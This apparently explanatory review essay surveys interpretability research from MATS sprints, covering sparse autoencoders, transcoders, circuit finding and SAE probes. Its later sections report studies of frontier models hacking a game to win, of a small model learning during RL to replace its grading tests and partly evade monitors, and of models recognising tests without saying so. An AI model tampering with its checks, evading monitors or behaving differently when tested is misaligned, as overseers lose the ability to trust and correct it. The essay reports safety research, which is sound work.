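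Their most interesting result came from the indirect object task with Mary and John. Wang and colleagues had found that some heads pass on a signal about the repeated name's position, but not what the signal was. The SAE features suggested it was whether that name had first appeared before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues then patched in activations from prompts with different names, extra text at the start and more distance between the repeated names. The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, compared with 43% when they changed only "and" to "alongside".

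### Where the heads look

All of this work takes the attention pattern as given. A head computes this pattern by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one, and SAEs trained on the heads' outputs don't explain why a head attends to some tokens more than others.

Farrell trained SAEs on queries and keys in *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, an undated write-up of a two-week MATS sprint. Farrell does not name the stream, but Nanda's winter 2023-24 stream is the most likely one, since the write-up builds on his code and data and treats SAEs as a tool that researchers had so far shown to be useful on MLP layers.

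In a two-layer model without MLPs, Farrell found that almost every feature of a head that looks at the previous token stood for one position in the text. The query feature for position 40, for example, matched the key feature for position 39. In an induction head, typical query features meant "I am X" and key features "I follow X", where X was a token or a group of related ones. Farrell tested this on the text "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D", which the model should continue with "urs". With the reconstructed attention pattern, the probability of "urs" was 0.88. Removing the key feature for "I follow D" lowered it to 0.008, while keeping only that feature gave 0.78. About 100 features were active at the time, so counting active features can make a simple mechanism look complicated.

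The method worked much less well on GPT-2 Small, where often about 85% of the features were dead. Farrell saw no clear difference between the model's induction heads, but Kissane and colleagues later found that one of those heads needs a longer match. They compared it with a different head and varied the length of the match directly, which probably explains why they found a difference.

### Tracing a feature back through an MLP

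Dunefsky and Chlenski faced a different obstacle, because an SAE feature in an MLP layer usually depends on many neurons, each of which responds nonlinearly to its input. Knowing what the feature means therefore doesn't explain how the model computes it.

Their solution was to replace the MLP with a straight-line approximation. Let g(x) be the feature's activation before ReLU, as a function of the MLP's input x. Around a chosen example x₀,

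g(x) ≈ g(x₀) + v · (x − x₀),

where v is the gradient of g at x₀, the direction in which g rises fastest. The vector v plays the part of the feature in the residual stream, before the MLP. A researcher can multiply it by the output of each attention head to estimate that head's contribution, or by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to see which tokens should activate the feature.

The approximation is good only near x₀. If g(x) were x² and x₀ were 3, the approximation would give 9.6 at x = 3.1, where the true value is 9.61. At x = 0 it would give −9 instead of 0.

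In one case study, the pair examined a feature in a one-layer model that seemed to respond only to the token for an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, as in computer code. When they ranked the whole vocabulary, that token came first, but a Hindi character also scored highly. When they put the character in a prompt, the feature activated, though less strongly. The usual method of reading the texts that most activate a feature had not revealed this.

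The method was misleading in another case. For a feature that responds to the ending of words like "don't", the approximation put attention's contribution, excluding the marker at the start of the text, at only 0.34. But when the pair swapped in the attention output from a text where the feature was inactive, the feature's activation changed by 1.12. In a two-layer model, they computed v at 48 examples. The vectors from the 24 examples where the feature was most active had an average cosine similarity of 0.70, where 1 means the same direction. The average similarity between those vectors and the other 24 was only 0.11. One vector can thus describe the feature fairly well when it is strongly active, but not in general.

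### The move to transcoders

The pair had planned to spend the research phase studying the strengths and limits of this approach, but they soon changed course. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (NeurIPS 2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda train transcoders, which are replacements for the MLP that are easier to analyse. Other researchers had already proposed transcoders but had not explored them in detail. The group credits its interest in them to a discussion with Joshua Batson, who worked on *Towards Monosemanticity*.

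A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but a different target. It receives the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output and the z values are its feature activations. The direct contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j is then

zᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · eⱼ),

where dᵢ is the earlier feature's decoder direction and eⱼ the later one's encoder direction. Only zᵢ depends on the text. If the product dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.5, the contribution is 2 when zᵢ is 4 and 0 when zᵢ is 0, but the connection between the two features is the same on every text. The gradient method could not offer this, because its v changed from one example to the next.

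Transcoders would be of little use if their features were less interpretable than those of SAEs. The researchers examined 50 random features from each without knowing which were which, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. The difference is too small to favour either, but the blinding makes this a better test than the ones for attention SAEs. On models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders matched or beat SAEs in the tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy, though the researchers had tuned the learning rate for transcoders only.

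They then studied how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. A few transcoder features in one MLP layer recovered most of the model's performance. These features did better than the same number of neurons until the researchers added the 24th feature, which raised every year equally and made the results much worse. Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder can lose information the real MLP uses, and that they, too, treat attention patterns as fixed.

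### How much of the sprint is public

Thirty trainees would form fifteen pairs, so these three projects are about a fifth of the projects in a full sprint, if Farrell's belongs to the same one. Other participants may have published without mentioning the sprint. These three are also probably better than average, since both pairs continued their work in the research phase, and people whose projects failed had less reason to write them up.

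A well-known line of work on why chat models refuse harmful requests began in another programme, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). *Refusal mechanisms*, posted in December 2023, came from a SPAR project mentored by Nina Rimsky. The researchers copied activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones and found six attention heads in a Llama 2 chat model that were enough to trigger a refusal. When they doubled the effect of those heads, the model refused to explain how to make a pie. The better-known finding that a single direction in the activations controls refusal followed in April 2024, and there is no good reason to credit it to one of Nanda's sprints.

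### How the results stand now

SAEs have lost much of their appeal since these sprints. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025) describes Google DeepMind's attempts to use them for practical tasks, notably on data unlike the training data. The results were disappointing enough that the team gave SAE research a lower priority. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and Nanda, who had advised the sprint pairs, all co-wrote the paper, so they had themselves become more doubtful about the method.

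Work on SAEs has nonetheless continued. *Sparse Coding*, an overview of the area, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers work on it. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, still hosted the GPT-2 Small attention SAEs in 2026. GPT-4o mini's description of one feature there, "concepts related to scale and magnitude in various contexts", is vague enough to show why interpretability is hard to judge.

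The overview also lists two criticisms relevant to the sprint results: SAEs can find interpretable features even in transformers with random weights, and SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. If an untrained network can yield interpretable features, a score of 80% interpretable is weak evidence that an SAE has captured what a trained network learned. This also affects the transcoder comparison, which relied on the same kind of judgement. The findings about "and" and the two induction heads are better supported, because Kissane and colleagues used SAEs to form those hypotheses but tested them by changing the prompts and measuring the model directly.

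## What have the sprints since late 2024 found?

The 2023 pairs reverse-engineered small models. More recent pairs have mostly studied why far more capable models behave as they do, and one pair studied models whose internals it could not see. Nanda's priorities shifted in the same direction, and in late 2025 his team announced a turn to the pragmatic work he had come to favour. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that the team now works on safety problems in today's models and tests its methods on tasks with measurable results. One of its aims, which it calls the science of misalignment, is to find out whether a model that does something harmful was scheming or just confused.

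A pair in the autumn 2025 sprint studied that question directly. Two projects from late 2024 still used SAEs, but on Gemma 2 9B, which is roughly 70 times the size of GPT-2 Small.

### Finding circuits in a larger model

Earlier methods for finding circuits of SAE features needed three SAEs at every layer, so an 80-layer model would need 240. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) used four SAEs, placed about ten layers apart in the residual stream. They argue that later layers get information from earlier ones only through the residual stream, so the features there include everything the rest of the model will use.

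To find the features that matter for a task, they trained a mask that gives each feature a value between 0 and 1 at each token position. At 1, the feature keeps its activation. At 0, it takes its average activation at that position across the task's prompts. Values in between blend the two. For example, if the activation is 6 and the average is 2, a mask value of 0.25 gives 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3. Training adjusts all the values together to keep the model's preference for the right answer close to the original with as few features as possible, and gradually pushes each value to 0 or 1. The features that end at 1 form the circuit. A feature that never varies within the task, such as one for Python code, can be left out because replacing its activation with the average changes nothing.

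The main alternative, integrated gradients, estimates each feature's effect separately and keeps the features whose effects are above a threshold. It can therefore keep an early feature but discard the later one that passes on its information. Caples and colleagues suspect this is why their mask did better, though they demonstrated the problem only in a toy example.

They tried both methods on the indirect object task, on subject-verb agreement ("The carpenters that the dancers praise" should continue with "are") and on two tasks of predicting the output of Python code. On every task, the mask recovered more of the model's performance with fewer features. In one case, fewer than 20 features recovered 95% of it. The indirect object task needed many features because a name can pass through the model only if each of the four SAEs has a feature for it.

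In one of the Python tasks, the model must look up a name in a dictionary, such as one of people's ages. If the name is missing, Python prints an error that starts with "Traceback". The circuit relied heavily on features that detect repeated tokens. If the name had appeared before, the model predicted an age, and otherwise it predicted an error. These features respond to any repetition, so the group wrote a dictionary in which "Ethan" was a value instead of a key. Looking up "Ethan" there causes an error, but the model gave "Traceback" a probability of only 7.8% and gave 66% to "1", the first digit of a plausible age. This is good evidence for the explanation, which correctly predicted a mistake that the group had not used to find the circuit.

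The method shows which features matter at four points, but not where or how the model computes them. Readers of the post pointed out that earlier work had already used learned masks to find circuits, and that the group had not compared its four SAEs with a denser set. One reader found a bug in how the published code computed averages, but its effect on the results is unclear. The newer paper *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* uses sparse linear regression to estimate how SAE features relate to each other, which a mask over individual features does not do.

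Caples and colleagues describe their post as an interim report that continues the sprint, and they do not separate the results of the two-week sprint from later ones. They published it on 10 January 2025, four days into the research phase, and planned to study tool use and mathematical reasoning next.

### An early success for SAEs that disappeared

In the other project from late 2024, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels tested whether SAEs were useful for a practical task. They trained probes on SAE features instead of raw activations to detect, for example, whether a sentence was grammatical or whether ChatGPT had written it. SAE probes should normally do worse, because raw activations contain more information. The pair hoped SAE probes would do better when training examples were scarce or wrongly labelled, because a probe that uses a small set of meaningful features is less likely to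 fit noise.

The results looked promising after two weeks. SAE probes beat the best ordinary method 27% of the time across more than 60 classification tasks, and 35% of the time when there were fewer than 34 examples. They did better still when many labels were wrong. The pair concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

By February 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had changed their minds. Their follow-up, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), found that ordinary methods could match SAEs where SAEs had seemed especially strong. It covered 113 datasets, and SAE probes gave no advantage with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data.

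*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* explains what went wrong. During the sprint, the researchers had counted how often an SAE probe scored higher on the test data. But two equally good methods with noisy scores will each score higher some of the time, and someone using them has to choose without seeing the test data. When the researchers chose using separate validation data, having SAE probes as an option did not help.

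Other gains shrank in the same way. When SAE probes could use every token of a text instead of only the last, their win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the competing method could do the same. During the sprint, an SAE feature also showed that the AI-written texts in one dataset ended with a full stop more often than the human ones, so a probe could succeed without learning anything about style. An ordinary probe turned out to show this too, although the SAE made it easier to spot.

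One reader objected that the study used the same layer for every task, which hurts SAE probes more if the model represents the relevant property in another layer. The study also tested only whether probes could detect properties the researchers had chosen in advance, so it provides little evidence about using SAEs to discover unexpected ones. Its detection results agree with the negative results that Smith and colleagues reported a month later.

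### Why models cheat at games

Reward hacking is getting a high score on a task without achieving the task's purpose. For example, a model asked to write a program might rewrite the tests so that a broken program passes. The cause could be a willingness to deceive or unclear instructions, and the behaviour alone may not show which.

Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, studied reward hacking in OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They had only API access, so they could send prompts and read the replies and summaries of the reasoning, but could not see the activations. They had seen sophisticated hacking in their environments only in closed models like these.

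They adapted a Palisade Research demonstration in which a model beats a chess engine by hacking. In their main version, the model plays tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board and needs four in a row to win. It can tamper with the game through a command line. The model gains 10 points for a win and loses 1 for a draw or loss.

The pair wanted to compare the models' motives, so they tried to rule out two less interesting differences. A model might play fairly only because it has not noticed that it can hack, so they told each one to read the game's code first. It might also underestimate its opponent, so they had it play a practice game against a strong one. They also gave the model an honest way to win by letting it buy a hint with the best next move. Without this option, each model hacked either almost always or almost never, which made it hard to tell whether it hacked by preference or because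 it could not win otherwise.

The point penalty for taking a hint had a large effect. As it rose, all three models took fewer hints and hacked more, roughly linearly. At 11 points, winning with one hint scores 10 − 11 = −1, the same as losing, and the three models almost never took one. Three weaker models, o3-mini and two sizes of GPT-OSS, often still did. At any given penalty in tic-tac-toe, Gemini 3 Pro was the most likely to hack and GPT-5 the least, and the order was the same in chess.

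The researchers call this cost-benefit analysis, but a model that only maximized points would always hack, since hacking loses no points. Something else must discourage hacking, perhaps a reluctance to cheat, but the experiment does not identify it. There were only 20 runs at each point penalty. If 10 out of 20 runs end in a hint, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 27% to 73%, so the overall trend is much more reliable than the rate at any single penalty.

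They then looked for the moment when a run turned towards hacking. They adapted a method from *Thought Anchors*, a paper on reasoning by Paul Bogdan, Uzay Macar and colleagues. (MATS lists Bogdan and Macar among Nanda's scholars in summer 2025.) The method restarts a run many times from just before an action and many times from just after it:

effect of an action = hint share after it − hint share before it

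The hint share is the number of runs that end in a hint, divided by the number that end in either a hint or a hack. If it is 0.7 before an action and 0.4 after, the action's effect is −0.3, a shift towards hacking.

For o3, the most important action was an attempt to read the opponent's source code. The researchers had compiled that code, so the attempt always failed and gave o3 no useful information, but runs that continued from that point ended in hacking more often. The attempt may reflect a determination, already present in the reasoning, to get the highest score, but the pair did not test this. They resampled only four of o3's runs and found no similar turning point for GPT-5.

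Both o3 and GPT-5 hacked more after losing the practice game than after winning it. When the researchers only told the models how a practice game had gone, the difference mostly vanished for o3 and shrank for GPT-5. In such tests, describing an experience in the prompt may therefore be a poor substitute for having the model go through it.

The work took two weeks and cost about $3,000, nearly all of it for model access. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, after the sprint's scheduled end on 31 October, so the results for that model must have been added later. Kroiz and Singh then stopped working on these games but continued to study the same question. In the research phase, they asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an investor pitch for a company whose main client was using its product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model raised the alarm in 65% of runs. This fell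 to 35% when they removed the ethically troubling content, and to about 3% when they also removed several other possible motives.

*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, turns this approach into a procedure in which researchers read the model's reasoning for hypotheses, then change the environment to test them. It covers six environments and repeats the finding that reward hacking is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models on multi-step tasks where they can skip checks or tamper with the functions that grade them. A benchmark like this shows how widespread hacking is on more realistic work than tic-tac-toe, while the sprint's design is better for finding out why a given model hacks.

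### Training a model not to cheat

Another project from the same training phase was about how to stop a model from learning to hack. *Steering RL Training* (2025) extends that work, with Nanda and Engels, the former trainee, as advisers.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a high reward more likely. The prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but not that the model could replace this function by writing its own. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end it hacked 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

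The researchers then added three monitors to flag hacks during training. One used the true answer, which is rarely available in practice. Another was a linear probe on the model's activations, and the third was a language model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Flagged answers either lost reward (a penalty) or were left out of the training step (screening). The researchers ran each combination three times.

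| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Result with penalty | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 100% | about 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Linear probe | about 80% | 0% hacking | 1 of 3 runs learned to hack |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 50% | no run above 20% hacking | 2 of 3 runs learned to hack |

A little hacking remained even when screening removed every successful hack. The screening kept correct solutions that also replaced the tests, so the model was still trained on replacing tests, which is part of the hack.

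Penalties can fail too, and *Steering RL Training* works through the arithmetic of one run that did. A properly formatted answer earned 0.5 points and passing the tests earned 3 more. The penalty was 3 points, and the monitor was a version of the true answer that the researchers had made wrong 10% of the time. The average reward for a hack was then

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest wrong answer earned only 0.5, so training still rewarded hacking more than honest failure. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.1, but it would also have punished innocent answers more heavily when the monitor wrongly flagged them.

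Despite being less accurate, the probe did better than this monitor. The researchers suggest that it may detect early signs of hacking. It may also have helped that the probe's mistakes were not random, because a model can't learn to avoid penalties that fall on innocent answers by chance. However, less accurate monitors generally harmed the model's programming more, and the judge harmed it a lot.

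They also tried inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting loopholes is fine and drops the instruction afterwards. This is meant to keep hacking from becoming a habit. Results varied widely between runs, and the prompt that best prevented hacking also hurt performance the most.

The model showed some signs of learning to evade its monitors. In one run its answers grew past 1,000 tokens, and the judge was worse at assessing long answers. In runs where hacking became established, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end, but there were too few such runs to be sure of the cause.

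The probe's good results depended on training it with labelled examples of hacking, including this loophole. A company that has not found a loophole in its training environment will not have examples of it. The researchers also turned off the model's reasoning to save money, and a reasoning model might find ways around the monitors faster. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, have since studied a similar loophole, where models rewrite the code that grades them, and also used signals from inside the model to counter it.

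*Steering RL Training* does not distinguish the sprint's results from those of the extension. At least part of the analysis of evasion came after the sprint, because it used Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025. The researchers have published their environment and list ideas for further work, but do not commit to pursuing any of them.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

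Experiments on misbehaviour are only informative if models behave the same way outside the experiments. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually look for it by reading what the model writes, but this would miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

In *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, Kroiz, Kocher and Hua looked for evaluation awareness that models don't verbalize. They describe the work as a project from the "exploration stream" of the autumn 2025 run and don't call it a sprint. It was probably one of the mini-projects from the education weeks, since Kroiz's sprint project was the one on reward hacking.

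They used a model that Hua and colleagues had built for *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*. It is a version of Llama Nemotron 49B further trained to use Python type hints (optional notes on what kind of data a function takes) when it is being tested but not when it is serving real users. Type hints therefore show whether the model has detected a test, even if it never mentions one. The group used the model after only the first stage of this training, when it still missed some of the cues it was meant to detect.

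They gave the model programming questions with prompts that ranged from obvious tests to obvious real use, and compared its answers with reasoning switched on and off. Even with reasoning off, the model used more type hints when the prompt suggested a test. They then made a steering vector by contrasting prompts about evaluation with prompts about deployment, and added it to the model's activations. Steering towards evaluation increased type hints and steering towards deployment reduced them, with reasoning on or off.

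The model sometimes reasoned even with reasoning switched off, and the group discarded the 17% of answers in which it did. In a second experiment, on different ways of asking the model to consider whether it was being tested, they discarded 60%, so the remaining answers may not be typical. The model's training also linked tests with type hints directly, so it could have learned to react to words like "evaluation" without understanding that it was being tested. The steering result is some evidence against this, because Hua and colleagues made the vector from the original model, before that training.

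The group also tried to find the point at which the model recognised the test. Tracking the probability of words like "evaluation" revealed little. Restarting the reasoning from seven different points, 50 times each, was more informative. In one example, the model often went on to mention a test even when restarted from an early point, so something before the first mention was already making it likely. In a second example, with a neutral question, this rarely happened. Two examples are too few to say which is more common, and the group describes this part of the work as incomplete.

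Montoya, Haskins and Adams tested the main claim more strictly in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, using models with the same type-hint habit. They left the reasoning on, but resampled it until they could detect no mention of a test. The Nemotron model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model used them 65 points more often. The effect Kroiz, Kocher and Hua found therefore seems real, but its size depends heavily on the model.

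Both studies rely on models that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also examines ordinary open models in scenarios that tempt them to misbehave, and finds that most almost never mention being tested. This is hard to interpret, because a model could notice the test without mentioning it.
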